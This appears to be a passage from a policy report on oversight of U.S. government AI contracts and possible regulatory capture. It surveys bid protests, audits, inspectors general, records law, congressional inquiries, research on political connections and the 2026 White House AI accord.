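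AI suppliers have filed bid protests since 2025. Ask Sage protested against the one-dollar chatbot deals, and Palantir against the Defense Intelligence Agency's MARS system. A taxpayer or journalist who suspects favouritism can't file a protest, and neither can some companies with products to sell.

Percipient.ai makes computer-vision software, which uses AI to analyse images. In 2020 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency invited bids for a single contract for a data repository and computer vision. Percipient could supply only the vision software, so it did not bid, and the contractor CACI won. CACI had to use commercial products as far as practicable, and Percipient asked the agency to evaluate its product. According to Percipient, the agency never tested the software as the analytical tool the contract called for. Percipient sued in 2023, relying on the same legal preference for commercial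 products that Palantir had used against the Army.

In *Percipient.ai, Inc. v. United States* (2025), seven of eleven judges on the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ruled that only an actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic interest in the award can protest. They did not decide whether the agency had broken the law. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *Percipient.ai, Inc. v. United States*.

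The ruling particularly affects AI companies because a model is often one component of a larger system. If the main contractor builds its own model at public expense, a company that already sells one cannot ask a court to enforce the preference for commercial products. But when an earlier panel sided with Percipient, the dissenting judge warned that the looser rule could let thousands of subcontractors sue and slow down major programmes, according to Blank Rome's *Federal Circuit Clarifies “Interested Party” Status in Percipient.ai v. United States*. Percipient might also have bid with a partner, and it did not claim to have looked for one.

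Other transaction agreements, such as OpenAI's with the Pentagon, are even harder to challenge. GAO generally considers only whether the agency had the legal power to use one, not whether it chose the right company. A protest on that ground can occasionally succeed. In 2018 GAO upheld Oracle's protest against a cloud-computing agreement worth up to $950 million because the Army had not met the conditions for awarding it. Judges at the Court of Federal Claims have disagreed about which of these agreements they may review.

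Competitors can protest orders under an existing contract only in limited cases. Under the Army's $10 billion Palantir agreement, the order must be large or go beyond what the agreement covers. The best time to object was when the Army merged 75 contracts into that agreement.

### GAO's audits

GAO also audits whole programmes, usually at the request of a congressional committee. It has a legal right to agencies' records and publishes most of its findings. In 2023 it found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance for buying AI. In July 2025 it reported that uses of generative AI at 11 agencies had risen from 32 to 282 in a year. In January 2026 it urged agencies to collect lessons from their AI purchases and apply them to later ones.

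These audits can show that an agency buys badly, but they seldom explain why a particular company won. A congressional committee could ask GAO a narrower question, such as whether the market research for each Palantir award came before or after officials chose the company. GAO would need months to answer, and the agency could reject its recommendations.

### Inspectors general

An inspector general works inside an agency, can open an inquiry without a complaint, and can compel companies to hand over documents. Trump dismissed 17 of them in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. Eight sued. Judge Ana Reyes ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors, because Trump could have given the notice and dismissed them again. The law therefore gives an inspector who investigates a friend of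 the president only a month's protection from dismissal.

Democrats have still asked for investigations from the Pentagon's inspector general, Platte Moring, whom Trump appointed after removing his predecessor. In May 2026, Robert Garcia, the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, asked him to examine a drone company that won its first Pentagon contract weeks after Trump's sons invested, according to House Oversight Democrats' *Robert Garcia Demands DOD Watchdog Investigate Shady Trump Family Defense Contracts* (2026). In August, Garcia and three senators asked for a wider inquiry into the $3.2 billion in awards to companies tied to Trump's sons (House Oversight Democrats' *Ranking Member Robert Garcia, Senator Elizabeth Warren, Senator Richard Blumenthal* (2026)).

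Moring does not have to grant such requests. He could be well placed to answer them, because he can read classified contracts and interview the officials who awarded them. But he can't discipline anyone, and the defence secretary can stop an inquiry that involves sensitive operations or intelligence, though Congress must be told.

### The Office of Government Ethics

The Office of Government Ethics writes the detailed conflict-of-interest rules, reviews the financial reports of senior nominees and negotiates agreements like Feinberg's. It can't issue subpoenas or prosecute, but its director can object in public, as Walter Shaub did in January 2017 when he called Trump's plan for his businesses inadequate.

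The office had neither a head nor a chief of staff in March 2026, according to a ProPublica article reproduced in beSpacific's *Trump Administration Documents Reveal a Web of Financial Ties*. On his first day in office, Trump rescinded President Biden's ethics pledge, which barred appointees from working on their former lobbying topics or clients for two years. Agencies' own ethics officials still do most of the daily work, but they answer to the people they advise. In the AI cases, the office mostly approved Feinberg's agreement and was consulted on Sacks's waivers, but the White House made the final decision on the waivers.

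### Public records

Anyone can request an agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if the agency refuses. But an agency can withhold classified material, trade secrets and internal deliberations. Those exemptions cover much of what an outsider would want from an AI contract, including the price formula, the military use and the reasons for choosing the supplier.

Spending databases give only a sum and a short description of each contract, but the contract's text can reveal the supplier's duties. The Intercept read the AI companies' Pentagon contracts and found that the companies were to advise the department on the risks of future AI models, including their own. The contracts said the companies were good at this, a claim that Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called dubious. A supplier that gives such advice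 could help define the dangers its customer should guard against.

The Freedom of Information Act does not cover the president or his closest advisers. The Presidential Records Act requires the White House to preserve their papers, but the public can request most of them only years after a president leaves office. In 2026 the Justice Department declared the Presidential Records Act unconstitutional. Judge John Bates disagreed in May and ordered the White House to comply with it, according to The Standing's *DOJ opinion declares Presidential Records Act unconstitutional* (2026).

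Officials' conversations with chatbots are a new kind of record. Trump reportedly spent hours questioning Grok at an Oval Office meeting with Musk in December 2025. House Judiciary Democrats (2026) wrote to him in October that any prompts his staff enter for official work, and the answers, belong to the United States. If someone keeps these records, they could show how much the White House relies on a contractor's product.

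### An outside inquiry into Rhombus Power

In October 2026 the Project On Government Oversight's *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling ‘Predictive’ AI* showed how much a watchdog can find out without legal powers. The reporter, Kyle Rempfer, investigated Rhombus Power, a Californian company that sells AI forecasts of military events. Its chief executive, Anshu Roy, claimed the system had predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine "months in advance almost to the day". In a letter to Ukraine's defence minister, he said it was accurate to within 12 hours.

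Rempfer had emails, military assessments, and interviews with former employees and officials, several of which indicated that Rhombus often failed to deliver what it had advertised. Military officials repeatedly warned Rhombus staff, including Roy, to stop going around the official contracting channels. When funding from Special Operations Command (SOCOM) was in doubt, Roy asked Michèle Flournoy for help, telling her, "I think it would be best if you talked to the Commander." Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, advised Rhombus and managed the consultancy WestExec. Staff in at least one command thought the company was using its relationships with senior leaders to cover up product failures.

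A lobbying report probably wouldn't contain that email. Rempfer told Federal News Network (*Did a well-connected defense AI company mislead military commands*, 2026) that officials find a strategic consultant or adviser less "terrifying", which may explain why a consultancy can get access to officials that a registered lobbyist would not.

He could not establish that the introductions won Rhombus its work, which includes a contract worth up to $200 million. The article concludes only that they appear to have helped. Some of the company's programmes are classified, so a command that Rempfer could not reach may have been satisfied with its work. Outsiders also cannot check the forecasts without a complete, dated list of them. If a system issued 60 warnings in a year and four came true, its maker could present only those four, but an officer who acted on every warning would have been wrong 56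 times.

A former Rhombus vice president has also sued, accusing the company of mishandling classified information to "falsely inflate" what its products could do. Rhombus replied that an outside law firm had investigated and found nothing to support his allegations. A court can order the company to produce the documents behind these statements, which a journalist cannot do.

### The False Claims Act and criminal law

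A company that lies to get paid by the government risks a suit under the False Claims Act. The Justice Department can sue, or a whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. Damages are three times the government's loss, plus penalties. If an agency lost $10 million because a vendor faked its accuracy tests, the vendor could owe $30 million in damages, and the whistleblower could receive $4.5 million to $9 million of that. An engineer who knows a product fails therefore has a strong financial reason to report it.

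The False Claims Act is well suited to false claims about AI products but not to favouritism. If an official gives a friend's company a contract without competition, and the company does the work and sends honest invoices, it has made no false claim. The Justice Department can also ask a court to dismiss a whistleblower's case. Whistleblower suits begin in secret, so there may be some about AI contracts that the public doesn't know about.

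The legal risk to companies may outlast this administration. The Government Contractor's *Post-Midterm Election Preparation For Government Contractors* (2026) warns that a new administration's Justice Department may be inclined to bring such cases. The usual time limit is six years, so a false invoice from 2026 could still lead to a suit in 2032.

Section 208, the criminal conflict-of-interest law, is the check on officials themselves, and they can go to prison for violating it. Only the Justice Department can enforce it. In 2025 the department cut its Public Integrity Section, which specialised in corruption cases, from about 30 lawyers to a handful. None of the officials in the AI cases is known to face charges. This is unsurprising even apart from politics, because a waiver makes participation lawful, a gift to adult children removes the conflict, and the president is exempt. Prosecutors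 have five years from a violation to bring charges. If an official broke the law in July 2026, the administration that takes office in January 2029 would have until July 2031 to charge them, unless Trump had pardoned them.

### What the minority in Congress obtained

Until 3 January 2027, Democrats in Congress can't compel answers to their questions, but their letters have produced some useful evidence. In January 2026, Senators Warren and Richard Blumenthal asked the Defense Department how it prevents conflicts of interest over contracts with companies tied to the president's family. Common Dreams reports that the department replied in March that it relied mainly on "diligent collection and review of financial disclosure forms for employees". Trump Jr. is not an employee and files no form, so this review could not detect his interests.

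Other letters mostly ask questions for the public record. In September, Democratic lawmakers asked defence officials about military operations that may have gone wrong because of AI (Law360, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*). In August, Garcia reminded 40 agencies that they must keep their messages, including those on apps such as Signal (House Oversight Democrats, *Ranking Member Robert Garcia Demands Agencies Not Destroy Records*, 2026).

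Companies have had reason to take such letters seriously since at least May, when three lawyers at Covington & Burling told clients that minority inquiries would "foreshadow the formal investigations to come" if control of Congress changed (Cooke, Sokolove and Schenk, 2026).

### The preservation notices of November 2026

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. On November 18, Robert Garcia, the incoming House Oversight chairman, sent 12 notices telling people to preserve records. House Oversight Democrats' *Incoming Oversight Chairman Robert Garcia Launches Document Preservation Letters* (2026) lists them. Much of the list is unrelated to AI and covers immigration enforcement, the Jeffrey Epstein files and the Trump family's cryptocurrency business.

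Two of the notices bear most directly on AI companies. According to Stevenson, the one to Trump Jr. covers questions about federal contracts, regulatory treatment and possible access to government information. The other went to Catherine Townsend, who runs the Trust for the National Mall, the charity that takes donations for the White House ballroom. Garcia's office names Nvidia as a top donor that allegedly received favourable treatment. Jensen Huang later testified that he did not know who at the White House had asked Nvidia for the money, so the charity's correspondence may be the best place to find out.

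A notice from the minority has little legal force, but it makes it harder for someone who deletes messages to claim later that he didn't know anyone wanted them.

The White House had already warned Garcia, in a letter of 9 November, that the planned inquiries "may cross the line into blatant criminality". NPR's *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records* (2026) reports that legal experts broadly rejected this because Congress has the authority to investigate the executive branch. On the day of the notices, the White House counsel, Will Scharf, wrote that officials need not comply with Democrats' requests while Democrats are in the minority, and that the letters were meant to "harass and aggrandize" (Gooding (2026), in *White House Rebuffs Robert Garcia, Democrats’ Demands for Trump Circle Oversight*). He is right that officials are not bound by a request from the minority,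 but they must still follow the federal records laws, whichever party controls Congress.

### What changes on 3 January

Committee chairs will then be able to issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or produce documents. They can also hold public hearings and refer matters to prosecutors, inspectors general and GAO. *The Government Contractor* predicts that committees will question programme managers and engineers as well as chief executives. The managers and engineers may be the most useful witnesses, because a programme manager would know when an agency did its market research for a Palantir contract and whether anyone had told the agency to choose Palantir.

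Congressional subpoenas are hard to enforce. If an official ignores one, the House or Senate can vote to hold him in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. The chamber can instead file a civil suit, but getting testimony that way can take longer than the 24 months a Congress lasts. The House subpoenaed Trump's former counsel Don McGahn in April 2019, and he testified 26 months later, in June 2021. Scharf has declined to commit the White House to obeying subpoenas, and his office has hired about 15 more lawyers, according to Bloomberg, as quoted in Political Wire's *White House Won’t Commit to Obeying Subpoenas* (2026).

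Democrats planned to get around this by sending subpoenas to companies, which have fewer grounds for refusing. The administration has tried to block these subpoenas in two ways. First, in August, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Applicability of Executive Privilege to Presidential Communications with Private Advisers* (2026) extended executive privilege, the president's right to keep some communications secret, to people outside the government. To qualify, according to the office, which gives the executive branch legal advice, a communication must relate to an official presidential decision, involve or reflect contact with the president or his direct advisers, and be confidential.

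If courts accepted this, a phone call in which Huang advised Trump on chip exports might be privileged. Palantir's emails to an Army contracting officer would usually fail the second condition, and a donation to the ballroom is hard to describe as advice. The opinion would therefore protect high-level conversations more than ordinary contract records. In Axios' *DOJ seeks to shield Trump advisers from Dem probes* (2026), Jonathan Shaub, a law professor who used to work in the office, said the opinion could be "a pretty significant weapon" against inquiries into private parties.

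The opinion does not bind judges. Executive Functions, a newsletter on presidential power, says it "exaggerates the state of the law" and that the exaggeration draws attention to the lack of precedent for its conclusion. Alyssa DaCunha, a lawyer who defends companies in congressional investigations, pointed out that Trump talks to so many business leaders that many would be surprised to learn they were presidential advisers. Nvidia, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX did not respond to Semafor's requests for comment for *Tech companies mum on Trump executive privilege memo* (2026).

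The administration's second measure, an order issued weeks before the new Congress, applies directly to contractors. It requires them to notify the government of congressional inquiries and coordinate with it, according to the law firm Sidley. Those that don't comply could lose their contracts or their eligibility for new ones. Some coordination is legitimate, since a contractor may hold classified files that it has no right to release. But every AI company saw what happened to Anthropic, and a supplier that wants to cooperate with Congress now has to consider how its largest customer will react.

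Congress also has powers that don't depend on a court. The Senate can refuse to confirm Trump's nominees until an agency hands over documents, and both chambers can attach conditions to an agency's budget. Senators who want the justification for the $243.9 million of Palantir services could probably get it sooner by refusing to confirm a Pentagon nominee than through a lawsuit.

### The fear of partisan inquiries

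The White House already calls the planned inquiries a "sham", and some lawyers who advise companies also expect political theatre. The Government Contractor tells contractors that preparing for these investigations "is not about guilt or innocence", and that committees want blockbuster hearings and embarrassing documents. It notes that after Democrats won the House in 2006, Henry Waxman held more than 100 oversight hearings, many of them on contractors. Garcia has reinforced that impression by announcing inquiries into "self-dealing, misconduct, and abuse" before he had the power to collect most of the evidence. Semafor reported before the election that top Democrats were still weighing how harshly to treat companies that had courted Trump, which should depend on what each company did.

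Oversight by political opponents is normal, and they have the strongest reason to investigate. Throughout 2025 and 2026, the Republican majority had the power to subpoena Palantir's justifications or Feinberg's waivers. The Nvidia inquiry shows that the two parties can ask the same questions. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) quotes the Republican senator John Curtis on the assurances to Nvidia's board: "Who in our government weighed in? What did they tell the board?"

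Garcia could make his inquiries more credible by including some cases that embarrass his own party. Rhombus is one candidate, because Flournoy served under President Obama and founded WestExec with Antony Blinken, who became Biden's secretary of state. Palantir's awards under Biden are another. If the committee asked the same questions about those contracts and Hadrian's proposed loan, critics would find it much harder to accuse it of singling out Trump's friends.

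### Reform proposals

Most of the proposed reforms would give outsiders more information or make an existing check harder to remove.

| Gap | Proposal | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of a component cannot protest when an agency ignores their product | Let them sue, as the first Percipient panel did | More lawsuits and delays |
| The owner of a contractor can hold a temporary government post | Bar contractors from these posts | Less expert advice from industry |
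| A president can dismiss an inspector general after 30 days' notice | Allow dismissal only for misconduct or another stated cause | Harder to remove a poor inspector, and courts may strike the limit down |
| An official can outlast a subpoena | Make courts decide these cases quickly | An easier weapon for a partisan majority |
| The public must request each conflict-of-interest waiver | Publish all waivers automatically | Less privacy, which may deter some recruits |
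| The public cannot see which AI systems agencies buy | Keep a public register with contract numbers | Staff time, and some secrets to protect |
| Contracts reveal little about how a product works or was tested | Require a fact sheet from every AI vendor | Paperwork, which weighs most on small firms |

The Protecting Our Democracy Act, which passed the House in 2021 but not the Senate, included both the limits on dismissing inspectors and the faster subpoena cases. Publishing waivers automatically would restore a requirement that Congress introduced in 1989 and dropped a year later.

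The fact sheets come from *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists paper on state governments by Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari. They analysed thousands of AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah and found that 77 per cent of the provisions were boilerplate, 5.3 per cent concerned transparency and 2.4 per cent concerned fairness and accountability. They recommend a fact sheet before each award and renewal, standard clauses on responsible AI, and closer review of riskier purchases. Under GSA's new clause, vendors already send some of this information to federal contracting officers, so the main gain would be making it public. Someone would also need to check the fact sheets. Otherwise agencies would be relying on the vendor's claims, as Rhombus's customers did.

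The register and the published waivers look like the best value, because they would cost little and help with every other check. A competitor would learn of an award in time to protest, and a committee would know which documents to request. Neither measure would address the hardest case, in which a relative of the president invests in a government supplier. The ethics scholar Kathleen Clark doubts that Congress should ban such investments.

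Trump would have to sign any of these changes into law, or two thirds of each chamber would have to override his veto. Democrats could attach the cheaper ones to the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto. Agencies could publish waivers and contract lists now, without a new law.

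## Whether the cases amount to regulatory capture

Publishing waivers and contract lists would make accusations of capture easier to prove or dismiss. But outsiders can already test those accusations against what courts, agencies and reporters have made public. The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Tie | Decision | Benefit | Rule that applied | Evidence of cause | Official explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
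| Palantir | Co-founder is a major Trump donor; many former officials on staff | No-bid awards and a memo to fund its services | Up to $300 million (Agriculture) and $243.9 million (Pentagon) | Written justification for skipping competition | The memo starts from the supplier; no link to the ties | Fits existing systems; such memos are routine |
| xAI | Musk led DOGE | Pentagon agreement | Ceiling of $200 million | Section 208 while Musk was in office | Timing only | Faster use of commercial AI |
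| Anthropic | None; a quarrel over terms | Exclusion from Pentagon work | Less competition for rivals | Two supply-chain statutes | Officials' own memos; no request from a rival | Supplier might not perform as needed |
| State AI laws | Company lobbying; Sacks's stakes in start-ups | Order to challenge the laws | Fewer rules to comply with | Section 208, waived for Sacks | Sacks argued for the order; his motive is unknown | One national standard |
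| Cerberus | Feinberg co-founded it; his children's trusts may hold his old stake | Places for four companies on the Golden Dome contract | Chance of orders, value secret | Section 208 and an ethics agreement | None published | Feinberg has no direct responsibility for purchases |
| Vulcan Elements | Trump Jr. is a partner in an investor | Pentagon loan of $620 million | Estimated value rose tenfold | No ethics rule for a private citizen | Sources say a presidential aide requested it | No preferential treatment |
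| Nvidia | Huang's access to Trump; $25 million gift | Easier chip sales to China | Access to Chinese buyers | Export-control law, with no duty to invite comments | Huang largely persuaded Trump | Keeps China dependent on American chips |
| GSA clause | Suppliers' public comments | Narrower duties in AI contracts | Lower costs and risks | Class deviation | Requests match parts of the final text | Feedback from those affected |

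### Applying the three-part test

The campaign against state AI laws comes closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test, which requires a standard for the public interest, a shift in policy from that standard towards the industry's interest, and industry efforts that plausibly caused the shift. Suppose the standard is that developers of advanced AI should face some binding safety rule, state or federal. In his December 2025 order, Trump sought to remove state rules when there were almost no federal ones to replace them. Several large companies had lobbied for that result, Congress had refused it, and Sacks then argued for it inside the White House. But someone who thinks a single national market serves the public best would not see the order as a shift away from the public interest. The damage is also uncertain, because the order cancelled no law by itself.

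Nvidia's part in the easing of chip sales is well documented, because Huang made the case in person. Few people dispute the government's own aim of keeping powerful chips away from China's military, so it can serve as a standard for judging the new policy. It is too early to know whether the policy departs from that aim, because that depends on who uses the chips and whether Chinese companies keep developing their own. The delay over Megaspeed did go against action that Trump had approved, but nobody has shown that Nvidia asked for it.

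Palantir has received enough no-bid awards to meet the "repeatedly" part of the test, and the company lobbies. Whether agencies gave up a fair price or a better product depends on whether a competitor could have done the work. The Agriculture Department at least considered Salesforce and IBM. The Pentagon has published no comparison for its $243.9 million, so that part of the test can't be judged.

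On present evidence, the xAI agreement does not amount to regulatory capture. It was one of four awards with the same ceiling, and there is no record of Musk or the company asking for special treatment. Project Meridian could become a better example, since Musk and Luckey are advising on technologies that their own companies sell, but the panel has not yet reported.

Feinberg had a potential conflict of interest, which is different from capture. Nobody has identified a decision that he steered towards a Cerberus company, or an attempt by one of those companies to get him to do so. In the Vulcan case, there is better evidence that the White House departed from its usual practice. If Navarro acted on his own initiative to please the president's family, that would be favouritism rather than capture, because the company would have done nothing to cause it, even though taxpayers may have lost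 and the investors gained.

Anthropic's exclusion also fails the third part, because the trade associations sided with the company. Suppliers publicly asked for changes to the GSA clause and got many of them, so their effort is clear. But most of the changes left the government's data well protected, and only the cap on removal costs looks like a possible loss to the public.

A reader can reasonably suspect that capture occurred in at least one of the eight cases without being able to prove it in any of them. If each case independently had a one-in-five chance of being capture, the chance that at least one was would be 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83 per cent. But the cases are not independent, since one president had a hand in most of them, and they are not a random sample of government decisions, because critics and reporters picked them out for looking bad.

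### Research on whether connections pay

Studies of many companies can help where documents about one company are missing. In *Politically Connected Boards of Directors and the Allocation of Procurement Contracts* (2013), Eitan Goldman, Jörg Rocholl and Jongil So identified S&P 500 directors with a political past and sorted the boards by party. They then compared the companies' federal contracts before and after the 1994 elections, when Republicans took both chambers of Congress. Companies with Republican connections won significantly more contract money afterwards, and those with Democratic connections won less. The result held after they accounted for industry and other differences between companies.

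Comparing firms' contracts before and after the 1994 congressional election is a good design because no company could choose the result. A firm that made good products in 1993 probably still made them in 1995, so a sudden change in its contracts suggests that connections mattered. But a new Congress may also want to buy different things, and more contracts for connected firms do not prove that the government got worse products.

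The finding applies only partly to AI, because many AI suppliers are much younger than the companies in the study and their best-known ties are to the president and his appointees rather than to Congress. Yet the elections of November 2026 nearly repeat the study's conditions, since in both years the president's party lost both chambers while he stayed in office. If ties to Congress matter for AI contracts, suppliers with Republican connections should lose ground to those with Democratic ones from 2027. If the president's favour matters more, little should change before he leaves office.

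In *Political Influence and the Renegotiation of Government Contracts* (2021), Jonathan Brogaard, Matthew Denes and Ran Duchin studied what happens after a contract is awarded. They used the sudden deaths and resignations of politicians, which break a company's connection for reasons unrelated to its work. They found that connected companies bid low at first and then successfully renegotiated the amount, the deadline and the incentives. A company might, for example, beat a competitor's $100 million offer with one of $90 million and later get the price raised to $110 million. The original award would look fair, and the favour would be visible only in the amendments.

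Most critics of AI contracts have looked at how companies won them. Brogaard and his colleagues' work is a reason to check how the contracts later changed too, especially in agreements like the Army's with Palantir, where most of the money depends on future orders. Their work is less useful for the one-dollar chatbot deals. Those also started cheap and became more expensive, but Anthropic, which had little support in the administration, got a renewal much like OpenAI's.

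There is also evidence that competition has drawbacks. In *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies*, Rodrigo Carril, Andres Gonzalez-Lira and Michael Walker studied a rule that required Pentagon buyers to advertise contracts worth more than $25,000. Advertising attracted more bidders and lowered prices, but led to more cost overruns and delays. A buyer who approaches suppliers directly can leave out one likely to perform badly, but in an open contest that supplier can win by bidding low. The researchers estimated that simple adjustments to the rule could save 2 per cent of spending.

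A $300 million purchase differs from a $25,000 one because a bad choice costs far more and officials have more time to compare suppliers. The reasoning may still apply to AI, because it is hard to specify in a contract how reliable a model must be. But discretion helps only if officials use it to pick good performers, and Goldman and his colleagues' results suggest that connections can influence the choice. Agencies could check whether officials chose well by comparing overruns and delays on Palantir's no-bid contracts with those on similar, competitively awarded contracts. A good record would support the agencies' choice even if the company also had political connections.

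### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

Subpoenas from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, suggest that the AI industry does not control the government. In October 2026 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) summarises Curi's source as saying that the FTC wants records of security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and documents on privacy policies. The FTC also planned to make executives testify. Later that month Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and had said that people at other AI companies had received such demands too. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", Stanciuc (2026)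 reports in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*.

Under President Biden, the FTC ordered Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft to provide information about their AI investments and partnerships. In September 2025 it demanded information about chatbots' effects on children and teenagers from seven companies, including Meta, Google and xAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025). Both inquiries were market studies, which usually end in a report and can take years, although the FTC may use what it learns in an investigation (Claims Journal, 2025). The FTC's 2026 demands are more serious because they help the agency prepare for possible lawsuits.

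This is evidence against the claim that the industry has captured the whole government, but it is weaker evidence against capture in a particular area. A company could write the terms of one policy while a different agency investigated it over something else. An inquiry also commits the government to little until it leads to a penalty or an order. The FTC opened an investigation of ChatGPT in 2023 and was still pursuing it more than two years later.

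The FTC subpoenaed both Anthropic, which had quarrelled with the administration, and OpenAI, whose president had signed the White House accord two weeks earlier. The subpoena to Anthropic could be further punishment for the quarrel, but that would not explain the one to OpenAI. Comparing the demands sent to each company with its known safety incidents would show whether the FTC treats them alike.

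### Who wrote the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The signatories agreed to adopt internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess them, and set up a board committee to review the auditors' reports. The accord adds that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

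The idea for the pledge came from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced it to a White House state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, and talked to him about it, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), which draws on Gold's and Politico's reporting. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft. Jensen Huang gathered support among the other guests, and two of Politico's sources said he and administration officials helped shape the text. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of Microsoft came to the lunch, but neither company signed.

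The industry's "intent and action" is therefore better documented here than in any of the eight cases. It is harder to decide whether policy moved away from the public interest. The accord adds outside auditors and board reviews that the earlier, purely voluntary framework lacked, and it gives the companies no immunity from lawsuits. But it falls well short of a law requiring audits, and Rugaber and colleagues also note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

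The accord would amount to corrosive capture if it headed off a binding law. There may have been no such law to head off. Duball explains in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump already opposed federal legislation and Congress was deadlocked. Still, Zuckerberg raised the idea of an accord with Johnson, who largely decides which bills reach the House floor. After the meeting, Johnson told reporters that technological change had made an earlier House report's proposals obsolete. Democrats will control both chambers from January and can test the companies' motives by introducing the accord's steps as a bill. Signatories that oppose it would have trouble arguing that they wanted more than to avoid a law.

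### Whether anyone can enforce it

The text contained no penalties and no timetable. Trump called it "morally binding" and said a committee of about ten people would oversee it. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the White House announced some dates on 3 December. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and they committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They promised only to "aim to" have a board committee review compliance by that second date. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but they can't judge its standards unless it publishes them.

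In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the companies can define the scope and scale of their own oversight, which he sees as the main weakness. In the audits, for example, a company that hires its own auditor and writes the standards can choose an easy examination, and an auditor who is too strict may lose the client.

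Ball (2025), who also distrusts a central regulator, offers an alternative in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The government would authorise and oversee private bodies, which developers could choose to join. Developers that joined would have to meet a higher standard of care, and in return would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. Several bodies could compete, with safeguards to stop them from competing on leniency. Under this scheme, unlike under the accord, the government could hold a lenient auditor to account. But companies would also get a legal protection that the accord does not give them, so the stricter design is not less favourable to them in every respect.

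In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions unanswered. The voluntary commitments President Biden secured in 2023 were also vague about auditors. O'Brien and Miller noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

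The FTC might be able to enforce part of the accord indirectly, because it can act against companies that deceive consumers and has long brought cases over broken privacy promises. If a company advertised that an independent auditor had checked its models when none had, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. A promise to "aim to" hold a meeting would be much harder to enforce. Duball observes that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC.

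### Urgency and the shortage of suppliers

Some awards have an ordinary explanation, either that the need was urgent or that few suppliers could meet it. If this is the main reason for buying without competition, agencies would be expected to treat similar suppliers the same way with or without political ties. They would also be expected to keep emergency contracts short and invite bids once other companies can do the work.

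A shortage of suppliers explains the four Pentagon agreements of July 2025 fairly well. It explains the Agriculture Department's award less well, because that department knew of other large data companies. It does not explain why the White House would single out Vulcan from dozens of possible deals. It also does not fit Anthropic's exclusion, which left the Pentagon with one fewer supplier.

### Competition with China

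Trump describes AI as a race with China in which there is no "second place", and on the day of the accord he promised not to "stifle" the technology. An official who believes in such a race could refuse to regulate AI without any company asking him to. Even if the belief is mistaken, acting on it is not capture unless companies deliberately spread it.

Fear of China, however, can be used to argue for opposing policies. It led Republican committee chairmen to oppose the chip sales that Trump allowed, while Huang used the same fear to argue for the sales. Sacks's statement that China was rejecting the H200 should have made officials doubt Huang's argument. If they kept the policy after learning that Chinese companies would not buy the chips, concern about China would not explain it well.

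### A sincere preference for light regulation

Many people who have nothing to gain from AI companies also want few new rules. Dickinson, who would leave AI mostly to general law, argues that lawmakers cannot predict a fast-moving technology, that early rules can lock in early designs, and that agencies leave outdated rules in place because updating them is so laborious. An official who agreed with him would oppose most state AI laws for those reasons, and the companies' support for the same position would be a coincidence.

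The administration's preference for light regulation may be sincere in AI safety policy, but it does not explain most of the purchasing and investment cases. Dickinson values general law partly because it applies to everyone, "politically favored or not". A government that followed his reasoning would not charge a special fee on one class of chip sales, tell a company's directors whom to appoint, or try to cut a supplier off from private customers.

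The FTC's inquiry is closer to what he recommends, because the agency is applying ordinary consumer-protection law to AI companies. If it brings a case, the outcome will help show whether general law can do what critics want new rules to do. If it drops its inquiries without explanation while the government also attacks state laws, it will be harder to defend light regulation as a preference for general law over new AI rules.

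### Favouritism by the president

On this view, the state steers the companies and they adapt, so a company's benefits should change with its standing with Trump. Musk lost his influence after quarrelling with Trump, who threatened his contracts, and regained an official role after they made up. Trump helped Huang keep his job against the advice of national security agencies. Hegseth excluded Anthropic even though the Pentagon admired its models and it spent more on lobbying than OpenAI, which is hard to explain if industry money buys policy.

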